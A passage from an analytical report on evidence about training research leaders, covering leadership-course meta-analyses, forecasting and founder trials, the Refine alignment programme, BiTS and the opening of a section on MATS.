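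Later studies have mostly reached more people without using better outcome measures. *Revalidation of the Mentoring Competency Assessment to evaluate skills of research mentors* (Hyun, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) rechecked the questionnaire with 1,626 mentors, because the original sample was small and mostly senior white men. *National dissemination of an online research mentor training intervention* (Weber-Main, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an online module with 1,124 users. Again rating themselves in retrospect, users said their mentoring had improved.

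### What pooled studies of leadership training find

Many more studies cover managers outside research. *Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues, 2017) pooled 335 samples of employees and concluded that leadership training works much better than earlier reviews had suggested. The table compares its effects, in standard deviations, with those from *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003), which pooled studies of all kinds of workplace training.

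| Level | Leadership training | All workplace training |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Behaviour | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Results | 0.72 | 0.62 |

An effect of 0.72 on results would put the average trained leader ahead of about 76% of untrained ones. That is surprisingly large. People forget some of what they learn and use only part of the rest, and an organisation's results depend on many other things, so the effects should shrink from learning to results. One possible reason they don't is that different studies measured different levels, and organisations may measure results mainly for the programmes they believe in most.

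The fourth level contains another oddity. QIC-WD's *Leadership Training*, a summary for people who manage child welfare staff, reports that outcomes improved much more for organisations than for the leaders' subordinates. Leaders presumably improve an organisation largely through their subordinates, so the larger effect may partly reflect something other than training.

The average effect in the 2017 analysis depended heavily on study design, as Martin, Hughes and colleagues explain in *In pursuit of causality in leadership training research*.

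| Design | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained leaders only, before and after | 208 | 0.76 |
| Trained and untrained leaders, afterwards only | 62 | 0.78 |
| Trained and untrained leaders, before and after | 58 | 0.48 |

The first design can't separate the effect of training from that of ordinary experience on the job, and in the second, a selection effect can look like a training effect. The third largely avoids both problems, and its average effect is over a third smaller. The estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain some of the gap, but one would expect a gap in this direction if weak designs exaggerate the benefits.

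Even 0.48 may be too high. Of the 62 published studies with a control group that Martin and colleagues examined, only 28 assigned leaders at random. Among the studies where they could compare groups before training, the groups already differed in 9 of the 16 without random assignment and 1 of the 7 with it. A fifth of the 62 studies had ten or fewer people in at least one group.

The researchers who ran the randomized studies also had a stake in the outcome. In 25 of these studies, Martin and colleagues could tell whether the researchers had helped to design or deliver the training, and in 24 they had. On the other hand, trained and untrained leaders could mix in most of the 62 studies. If the trained leaders passed on what they had learned, the comparison would make the training look less effective than it was.

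Most of these studies measured something narrower than overall performance, such as how a manager treats staff. A research lead could improve a lot at that and only slightly at the job as a whole. If a course did improve a lead's overall performance by 0.48 standard deviations, the gain would be about the same as from using good interviews to choose the best of five candidates.

*A meta-analytic review of leadership impact research* (Avolio, Reichard and colleagues, 2009), an earlier and stricter review, included only studies in which researchers had deliberately changed how people led. More than three quarters of its 200 studies used random assignment. Training had an average effect of 0.60 in 37 studies (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.97). The average was lower in for-profit companies, at 0.34, though that figure also includes interventions other than training. Only two studies, with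 45 participants in total, measured an organisation's performance, such as its profit.

Martin and colleagues quote a 2004 review by Collins and Holton, who found that some management programmes were extremely effective while others "failed miserably". A new PI therefore can't assume that a particular course will have close to the average effect.

### Which designs work better

Lacerenza and colleagues found larger effects when organisers first studied what participants needed, gave them feedback, let them practise, spread the sessions out and held them at the workplace. HHMI's course included plenty of discussion and exercises but ran in one block, away from participants' laboratories. Participants liked being away, and one said they would not have felt comfortable at their home university discussing a problem in their laboratory. At UCSF, the most common suggestion was to spread the course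 over a longer period to give people time to try things out.

These findings come from comparing different programmes, not from experiments, so a feature may look effective because better-funded or more committed organisations use it. The findings on attendance are also hard to interpret, because voluntary courses had larger effects on behaviour but compulsory ones had larger effects on results. Volunteers may be keener to use what they learn, while compulsory courses also reach the managers who most need them. Courses for PIs are nearly all voluntary, so they may miss the lab heads whose students would benefit most.

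Kingsley-Smith, Farrier and colleagues (2024), in *Leadership development programmes in healthcare research*, reviewed the evidence closest to research leadership. They found 48 evaluations of programmes for healthcare researchers, and 163 of the 168 outcomes they classified (97%) were positive, which makes it hard to tell a good programme from a bad one. Most of the evaluations were questionnaires in which participants assessed themselves, and such questionnaires may be almost incapable of showing that a programme failed.

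Coaching, mentoring and project work were associated with benefits to the organisation, and seemed to matter more than the subjects a programme covered. Programmes taught only by outsiders did less well than those with some internal teachers. If these findings hold for laboratories, a university might do better to coach new PIs while they deal with real problems than to send them away for three days. But in 2025 Lacey, Haven and colleagues wrote in *A roadmap to good practice for training supervisors and leadership* that little is known about which kinds of training for research supervisors and leaders work best.

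### Consultants in Indian textile plants

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, directly measured the results of giving free management consulting to Indian textile plants. They compared 14 randomly chosen plants that received the consulting with six others. Consultants spent a month at each plant diagnosing problems, then four more months at the 14 plants helping managers adopt better practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

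When some of the same researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not adopted good management earlier mainly because they lacked information about it, and many new PIs may lack that information too.

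This is strong evidence that experienced managers can learn to run an organisation better, and that doing so can improve what it produces. It is weaker evidence for a three-day course, because the plants had consultants on site for five months. Cloth is also much easier to count than good research. And the consultants helped the plants make cloth more efficiently, but a laboratory also needs to choose questions that matter.

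### Managing people and choosing problems

The evidence on courses covers feedback, delegation, conflict, planning and mentoring, and it supports spending money on training new PIs in these skills. There is almost no evidence on whether a course can improve PIs' choice of research problems, because organisers have rarely tried to teach that and evaluators have rarely measured it. Pfund and colleagues' questionnaire covers whether a mentor encourages independence, but a mentor could score well on that while letting a student spend four years on a poor question.

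Better management might still improve research judgment indirectly. A lead who delegates well has more time to read and think. If students trust their supervisor enough to report bad results early, the supervisor can also stop a failing project sooner. Both effects are plausible, but higher staff ratings for trained managers don't establish either one.

A university could test these courses without turning anyone away by training half of its applicants this year and the rest the next. *Recognizing employees' contribution to effectiveness and values* used this design with 59 managers in a Swedish municipality, randomly assigning them to leadership training either immediately or after the study, and also recruited 583 of their employees. With 60 new PIs in each group, a similar trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, close to the 0.48 found in the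 better studies of managers. Laboratory members could rate how well their PI manages them, and outside scientists who did not know which PIs had taken the course could rate the problems each PI proposed to work on next.

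## Trials that taught judgment to forecasters and founders

Courses for new PIs seldom try to improve their judgment about which projects will succeed. Researchers have tried to teach that kind of judgment to people who forecast world events and people who start companies. They assigned the training at random, so these trials separate the effects of training from those of selection better than almost any other evidence on judgment.

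The forecasters took part in the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) says the project's purpose was to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction and whether people can improve. The project was one of five academic teams in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored until 2015. Forecasters answered questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone.

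### How the project scored forecasts

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the forecaster's probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who thinks an event is 90% likely:

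If it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If they think an event is 70% likely and say so, they can expect a score of 0.42, but if they say 100%, they can expect a worse score of 0.60.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of judgment. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained by the project scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Such surprises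 could average out because each participant answered 48 questions in the project's first year. Research leads see far too few agendas succeed or fail for surprises to average out in the same way.

### An hour of training

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and different ways of working. All had a degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. Some received no training, while others took an online course of about 45 minutes. Some worked alone, while others discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25.

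The more effective of two courses taught probability. Students learned to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in those cases. They also learned to average estimates from polls, models and experts. The course warned them about overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports what they already think.

At the end of the year, the project put 60 forecasters from the top 2% into five elite teams and called them "superforecasters". The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for forecasts made at different stages of a question.

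| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%. Trained people in teams did 22% better than trained people working alone, and superforecasters did 32% better than trained people in teams. Training did not help teams in the first or last week. Some of the "untrained" people had taken the other course a year earlier, which would make training look less effective than it was. Team members also received extra instruction in questioning each other's reasoning, so the gain from teamwork partly reflects training.

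Mellers and colleagues found that training improved forecasters' calibration and resolution. Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%. Those with good resolution give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who gives every research agenda the same 10% chance could be perfectly calibrated but would be no help in choosing between agendas. Since training also improved resolution, it did more than make people cautious.

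The superforecasters' lead is partly a selection effect. They earned their places through their first-year results, then got able colleagues and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, including revisions, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. If luck had produced their first-year results, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". But the elite teams may have improved their members' accuracy enough to hide some of the fall. The project could have separated the effect of selection from that of elite teams by randomly assigning half of the top performers to elite teams and leaving the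 others where they were.

Lasting differences between people did matter. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the skill of 743 participants was surprisingly consistent over two years, and that those with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness forecast better. But the project identified its best people from a year of scored forecasts, a record that a funder choosing a research lead doesn't have.

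*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) tracks the effect of a training course of no more than an hour over all four years. Trained people working alone scored 10% better than untrained ones in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains equal roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of individuals' scores, about what an employer gains by using good interviews to pick the best of a few candidates.

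The 2016 analysis left out people who attempted 30 questions or fewer, which could bring back a selection effect. Trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year, so this rule may have removed more people with low commitment from the trained group than from the untrained group. But training also helped in Mellers and colleagues' 2014 analysis, which kept nearly everyone.

Forecasters who returned after an earlier year in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had seen their own scores on dozens of questions. An hour of instruction therefore seems to have taught people something that a year of feedback did not. Instruction may also teach scientists things that experience does not, since their papers on average get no better with experience.

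The 2016 analysis also tested whether training helped the most able people more, as we would expect if judgment depends on a trait that shows only with training. The effect of training varied with ability in the first year, but the researchers thought this was because there was a limit to how accurate the best forecasters could become. They found no such pattern in the later years. Training therefore seems to have helped people of different ability by similar amounts, at least among educated volunteers.

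### Less noise, not more insight

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, found that the course worked almost entirely by making forecasts less erratic. The project's designers had expected it to correct biases.

They illustrate the difference with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 25%. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. An informed forecaster who has seen the first toss will say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. A noisy forecaster has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, so also says 0% or 50%. The noisy forecasts average the correct 25%, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

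Satopää and colleagues estimate bias and noise from many people's forecasts on many questions, because the two can't be told apart in a single forecast. They used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The table shows how much each route reduced the Brier score from the comparison group's level.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
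| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

For people working alone, nearly nine tenths of the benefit of training came from reducing noise. They had apparently learned to use what they knew more consistently, rather than to notice anything new. However, noise in the model includes overconfidence, so if the course mainly stopped people from giving extreme answers, that would also appear in the last column.

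Researchers' judgments of proposals are probably noisy too. Disagreement between researchers, like that found by Baig and colleagues, could come from stable differences in taste, but some of it may be variation that the same person would show from one week to the next. A research institute could check this without waiting for projects to finish by asking leads to rate the same proposals twice, a month apart. If the two ratings differed a lot, a short course might help even if it taught nothing about the field.

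A funder might get the same benefit without a course. In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simply averaging several people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If five reviewers' random errors are independent, averaging their ratings removes 80% of the noise variance. It can't remove an error that all five share, such as a fondness for fashionable topics, and it doesn't produce the unusual insight funders hope for in someone starting a new agenda.

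### Founders who learned to test their ideas

A founder's job is closer to a research lead's than a forecaster's is, because founders have to decide whether to continue, change direction or stop, while forecasters only have to predict what will happen.

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues have run the main trials with founders. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) describes the first, which followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. Half, chosen at random, also learned to work like scientists: they had to explain why their idea should succeed, make predictions that could prove them wrong, and test those predictions. According to Innovation Growth Lab, one of the programme's funders, this group also learned to set clear thresholds for deciding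 whether a prediction had held up.

For example, a British seller of consumer electronics had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a particular problem. If so, he should sell more by advertising solutions than products. He tried this with memory cards, presenting each card as the right one for a particular device. These cards began to sell much better than the rest, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

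Because both groups had the same number of sessions, any difference between them should come from the scientific method rather than from attention, contacts or general business advice. Each instructor taught both groups, so differences in teaching ability shouldn't matter much, but the instructors knew which group they were teaching.

In the first trial, according to Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*, the trained group changed direction more often (19 times versus 11) and averaged more revenue (€7,800 versus €900). It also had more dropouts (24 versus 20), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

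Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, then combined this trial with three more, covering 759 firms in total. The table shows the effects of learning the scientific method. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Trial | Firms | Increase in share dropping their idea | Extra revenue per firm |
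|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points (p = 0.65) | €10,799 (p = 0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points (p = 0.04) | €1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points (p = 0.08) | €3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points (p = 0.04) | €12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points (p = 0.001) | €6,999 (p = 0.03) |

About 39% of trained founders dropped their idea during the study, compared with about 29% of the others, and they did so 2.7 weeks sooner on average. Both groups made about the same number of major changes of direction, but training raised the chance of making exactly one by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the chance of making more than two by 3.7 percentage points.

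The evidence on dropping ideas is good, because the effect is in the same direction in all four trials and is unlikely to be chance in the combined sample. The evidence on revenue is much weaker. Most firms earned little or nothing, but one earned almost €1.5 million. In a group of about 380 firms, that firm alone would add €3,900 to the average, more than half of the reported gain. The raw correlation between training and revenue was only 0.04, and chance would produce one that large in more than a fifth of such samples. The p-value of 0.03 comes from a model that adjusts for instructors and allows for similarities between firms in the same class. Such models can make estimates look more precise than they are when there are few classes.

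It is harder to tell whether the trained founders dropped the right ideas. Camuffo and colleagues think the training helps founders find promising ideas sooner and makes them demand stronger evidence before they commit to one. The demand for stronger evidence could by itself explain why more of them quit. But founders who have only become harder to convince are no better than before at telling good ideas from bad. If one idea in five was good and trained founders dropped ten more ideas at random, they would lose two good ones on average.

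Novelli, Coali and Gambardella (2022), in *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation*, used data from two trials of training for founders. Trained founders valued their own ideas more cautiously, and those who kept going did better than untrained founders who kept going. Novelli and colleagues attribute the better performance to learning, but selection could also produce it. If trained founders gave up more of the weak ideas, the surviving firms would be better on average even if the course had improved none of them. The trained group did not drop significantly more good ideas by mistake, which is encouraging, but this result depends on an estimate because nobody can observe what an abandoned idea would have earned.

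The finding on changes of direction has also shifted. The first trial found that training led to more changes. An earlier version of the larger study, also titled *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published version reports no clear change in the number, but more firms changing direction exactly once. Camuffo and colleagues explain that few firms in the first trial changed direction more than once, so that trial could not have revealed this pattern. Their explanation is plausible, but they worked it out after seeing the results, so another trial would have to confirm it.

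No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, lists only a larger study by the original team. Members of that team also took part in a later trial with entrepreneurs in Tanzania, which SDA Bocconi lists among Camuffo's publications. The follow-up was also short, lasting at most 16 months and only nine in London. Over that period, a founder who gave up a valuable but slow idea would seem to have made a good decision.

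### What could carry over to a research agenda

The forecasters' questions got definite answers after an average of 102 days, and founders can find out within weeks whether customers will pay. A research agenda may produce no such signal for years, so it lacks the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for sound intuition. But the training doesn't always need that feedback. Forecasters used what they had learned in an hour for the rest of the year, and some of those habits would make sense for a research lead who will wait five years for an answer.

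Explicit predictions are the easiest part to carry over to research leadership. A lead can break an agenda into assumptions, give each a probability, and write down when the evidence should be available. If an agenda depends on four independent assumptions and each is 80% likely to be true, there is only a 41% chance that all four are true, which people who feel confident about every step can easily miss. The lead may be able to check two or three of the assumptions within months and find out early if the agenda is in trouble. This practice may be worth teaching even to experienced leads, since senior academics predicted the results of experiments no better than junior ones.

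Funders have already tried to use some of this training. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), cites the one-hour course and describes a game for training the funder's staff in calibration. Better calibration should help grantmakers know how much to trust their own judgment, but it would not necessarily help them recognise the best proposal.

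Using base rates also has reasonable support. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the principles behind their explanations, and those who cited comparison classes made more accurate forecasts. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be both more accurate and more likely to use comparison classes. A lead could ask how many of the group's last 20 similar projects produced a clear result, and how long they took. This should work well for small projects and for schedules, but the right comparison class for a new agenda is much less clear. Most attempts to found a new field presumably fail, so a lead who relied too heavily on that rate would never start one.

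Stopping rules have the most direct evidence, because trained founders dropped more ideas and dropped them sooner. A lead might decide in January to abandon a method unless it beats a simple baseline on two out of three tests by June. This makes it harder to keep excusing a favourite project. But the founders learned to set thresholds as part of a larger method, and no trial has tested the thresholds separately. Thresholds could also do more harm in research than in startups, because a sound research idea can produce nothing for a long time. Strict thresholds probably suit experiments and short projects better than a whole agenda.

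Neither group of trials tested the hardest part of agenda-setting judgment, which is finding a problem worth working on. The forecasters answered questions the tournament gave them, and Camuffo and colleagues studied founders who had already identified a problem.

The forecasters also didn't have to judge how much an answer mattered. An agenda with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units has an expected value of 5, while one with a 60% chance of a result worth 3 units has an expected value of 1.8. A lead who knew both probabilities exactly could still choose the wrong agenda if they couldn't tell which result was worth more. Nobody has run a randomized trial of whether people can learn to judge how much a result is worth.

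## Refine and other courses for people who would set research agendas

In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI safety company Conjecture, ran Refine, a three-month programme meant to teach people to find new research directions. The trials with forecasters and founders had not tried to teach this skill. Refine was the most direct attempt in AI alignment to produce people with their own research agendas. Shimi wanted each of the five participants to develop an approach radically different from existing ones, but he later concluded that none had.

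### A course without specialist mentors

Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Conceptual alignment research asks what the alignment problem is and what a solution could look like. He thought none of the existing approaches would fully solve alignment, so the field needed many more people trying different ones. Most programmes relied on mentors who already had an agenda, and newcomers learned the mentor's view of the problem along with the skills. People who worked alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

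Refine's solution was a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would look for the strengths and weaknesses of almost any idea without steering people towards one approach. This also saved established researchers time.

The participants first read posts by five of those researchers. They then spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people reason about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was useful in it and where it failed. If they found a way to improve the idea, they continued with it. If not, the participant wrote it up and started on another.

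This gave participants quick feedback on many ideas, but the feedback was one person's opinion, not evidence of which ideas would work. Shimi also gave up the specialist mentor that Nanda's method depends on. That may have been unnecessary, since the most successful students in Ma and colleagues' study tended to leave their mentor's topic.

### Five participants and their outcomes

Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and then for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, financed the programme, which paid participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing.

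A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi reviewed the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He did not say which person had which outcome.

| Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches |
| 1 | Still developing an idea |
| 1 | Found a neglected way to help the field grow |
| 1 | Wanted more skills before working directly on alignment |

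Shimi wrote that the result was 0 out of 5 by the original target alone, but he was happy with much else. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and became more productive. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply. Other researchers were more critical, and some participants had worked in the field before Refine. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

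Courses for new PIs get equally favourable reviews, and their organisers usually treat those reviews as evidence of success. Shimi had set a target that participants could clearly miss, which is rare among such programmes. If he had relied on the survey, Refine would have looked very successful.

### Recruitment, selection and content

Shimi blames the result on three things, one of which is recruitment. He advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers come from, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He writes that there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. Refine was meant to protect people from the field's assumptions, but it recruited them from places where those assumptions were already common, so it was barely a test of its own theory.

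Shimi also thinks he should have selected harder for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work immediately, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. He says most participants did well on these overall but each had at least one to improve, which suggests he thinks people can develop them. Coping with material difficulties also depends on money, since a researcher with a salary guaranteed for three years has fewer of them.

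The third cause is the content of the sessions, which was mostly feedback and discussion of two of Shimi's themes in the theory of alignment research. He would now begin with structured exercises, attempts to find holes in models of alignment, and a broad tour of current work. This is a partial retreat from his original plan, in which he argued that newcomers need a few key ideas more than knowledge of all the literature. If people need a thorough grounding before they can do anything original, they may have to risk absorbing the field's assumptions.

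Refine can't settle whether research judgment is a trait or is learned, because Shimi ran one course with one group. The recruitment and selection could explain its results, but so could the weak teaching. To tell these explanations apart, he would have needed to give the same course to people chosen differently, or a different course to similar people.

He decided against a second cohort, partly because pursuing the course's goal properly would take more effort and he thought his own research was more neglected. MATS was also expanding, though it pairs participants with mentors who already have agendas. He had also come to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation.

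### What five people can show

Some people in the field think Shimi judged Refine too harshly. They argue that even if a programme does everything right, very few people will find a new direction, and the most common success will be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, two of the five succeeded. Another suggestion is to ask established researchers whether participants seem well on the way to promising new directions. Five such researchers had agreed to assess at least some of the participants' work, but Shimi's review does not give their individual verdicts.

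The critics' more convincing objection is that the programme was too short. An agenda can take years to develop, and Shimi counted the results within weeks. But a longer programme would have to be very good to justify keeping able people from what they would otherwise have done. Relaxing the target after seeing the results also makes it easier to find a success.

Even if the target and the timing were right, five people would be too few. Suppose each participant has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The probability that all five fail is:

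P(0 out of 5) = (1 − p)⁵

If the success rate were 10%, Refine would still have had a 59% chance of producing no successes. The result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, which nobody would expect for a goal this ambitious.

A 10% success rate could be excellent. If only 1% of similar people would create a new agenda without the programme, Refine would have made this ten times as likely. An evaluator would need about 100 participants (20 cohorts of Refine's size) and 100 similar people who did not take part to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

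### Courses for designing large research programmes

Outside alignment, two organisations teach scientists to design coordinated research programmes, which are too big for one laboratory and too far from a product for a startup. These programmes are modelled on those of DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose programme managers set an ambitious goal and fund several teams to pursue it. Choosing that goal is much closer to setting an agenda than anything taught in the usual courses for new PIs.

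Both courses originated with Joshua Elliott, a former DARPA programme manager. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Welcome to the Big If True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*, he noticed in late 2022 that newer agencies modelled on DARPA had trouble finding and training programme leaders. He mentored potential managers for one of them, the health research agency ARPA-H, and concluded from this that such leaders can be trained. But the people he mentored were already candidates for the job, so some might have done well without his help.

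Elliott and Ben Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research lab, then developed a course called Brains. The part-time course lasts 15 weeks, according to Speculative Technologies' *Humanity Needs New Frontiers*. About 100 people apply each year for 16 places. Participants learn to develop a programme, manage scientific teams and, above all, pitch to funders or employers.

Speculative Technologies judges Brains by how many fellows lead a coordinated research programme two years later. The first cohort finished in April 2024 and the second in May 2025, so the lab did not yet have a two-year count when it planned an interim evaluation after the second cohort. Five of the 16 fellows in the first cohort dropped out, as did one in the second. Excluding dropouts can inflate the success rate. If three people from the first cohort went on to lead programmes, that would be 27% of those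 who finished but 19% of those who started.

Elliott's later course, Big if True Science (BiTS), is similar and is run at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors fund science. The nonprofit's *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)* describes a 15-week course, mostly online, with at least ten hours of work a week. The total is at least 150 hours, more than five times the length of HHMI's course for new PIs.

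Fellows learn to step back from their own work and ask what would transform a field. They phone several people a week in laboratories, companies and government agencies, and meet one-to-one with mentors, many of whom have run such programmes. They also study budgeting, risk and how to get a technology into use. At the end, they present a three-page proposal to funders.

BiTS usually admits 10 to 14 people at a time, and many have already led large projects. Renaissance Philanthropy's *BiTS Fellows* lists a chemist who had managed over $100 million in government energy grants and a surgeon who had directed London's major trauma system for a decade. The fellows' later success may therefore be largely a selection effect.

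The clearest results come from the 2025 cohort that BiTS ran with SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Introducing the Inaugural EU Cohort of the Big if True Science Accelerator* names ten fellows. Two of them now lead SPRIND research competitions with budgets of at least €10 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Applications Open for Big if True Science Accelerator x SPRIND Second Cohort*. With so few fellows, the 95% confidence interval for that 20% success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

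One of the competitions, on continuous monitoring of female hormones, was the project of Ida Tin, a former chief executive of Clue, a women's health app with over ten million users. She might well have found a funder without the course.

Renaissance Philanthropy reports that BiTS alumni have started nonprofits and companies and are together raising over $20 million, but it does not say how many fellows are involved or how much of the money funders have committed.

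### How a shortage of money can look like failed training

To lead one of these programmes, a fellow needs a good plan and a funder who can pay for it. For a whole cohort:

share who lead a programme = share with a fundable plan × share of fundable plans that get money

Suppose a course doubles the share of people with a fundable plan from 20% to 40%. If every such plan got money, the number of people leading programmes in a cohort of 16 would rise from about three to about six. If only one fundable plan in five got money, the expected number would rise from 0.6 to 1.3, and even with the course there would be about a one in four chance that nobody in the cohort led a programme. An evaluator who counted only programmes could easily conclude that the course had failed.

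Speculative Technologies seems to have run into this problem. The lab reported in *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2024* that one-off programmes in materials and manufacturing were harder to fund than it had expected. A year later, in *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025*, it concluded that coordinated research programmes are now "bottom-of-the-funnel limited", meaning that the main shortage is at the end of the pipeline, where people with plans need someone to back them. The lab also described 2025 as a year of suspended university grants and hiring freezes at American research agencies, which would have left Brains fellows with fewer funders and fewer jobs.

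Training programme leaders costs far less than funding their programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $250,000 to support BiTS, while a single SPRIND biomanufacturing competition has a budget of €40 million. Philanthropists could therefore easily train more people than they can afford to fund.

Renaissance Philanthropy sees a different shortage. Its chief executive, Tom Kalil, says in a press release that capital has never been more plentiful but that too few institutions can use it well (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). The organisation also expects biosecurity to run short of people with credible plans soon, because funders are preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars there. Both organisations could be right about their own fields, but each view also suits the organisation that holds it, since Speculative Technologies relies on donations and Renaissance Philanthropy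 trains people to write plans.

AI safety currently looks more like biosecurity than materials science, because Coefficient Giving reports a shortage of people to work on promising projects. If someone repeated Refine now and it failed, a lack of money would be a less likely explanation.

A generous funder can also make a course look better than it is. SPRIND was a partner in the 2025 cohort and was looking for people to lead its competitions. It has launched around 20 since 2019, so it would probably have launched some without BiTS. If the two successful fellows took the place of other designers, the course helped their careers without increasing the number of programmes. Fellows also learn to pitch, so they might win money by presenting the same plan better.

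Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by judging the fellows' plans directly. Speculative Technologies has kept the fellows' intermediate and final drafts, and proposals from applicants it rejected. Outside experts could rate the drafts without knowing which came first, and their ratings would not depend on how much money funders had that year. Each plan would need several raters, since researchers often disagree about proposals. An editor would also have to put every draft into the same format, or the experts might mistake better writing for a better choice of problem.

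## MATS: selecting and training alignment researchers at once

Unlike Refine, MATS relies on specialist mentors who already have research agendas. In spring 2026, MATS reported 527 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Fellows spend ten weeks on a research project under a mentor, and more than 80% then get funding and mentoring for another 6 to 12 months. (The cohort that starts in January 2027 will have 12 weeks, according to MATS.)

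MATS staff leave most of the choosing to researchers. Advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects, an arrangement MATS calls a "chain of trust". Because the same mentor may pick a fellow, teach them and later recommend them to an employer, it is hard to tell from a fellow's career how much the teaching contributed.

### Why Kidd thinks leads are the scarce input

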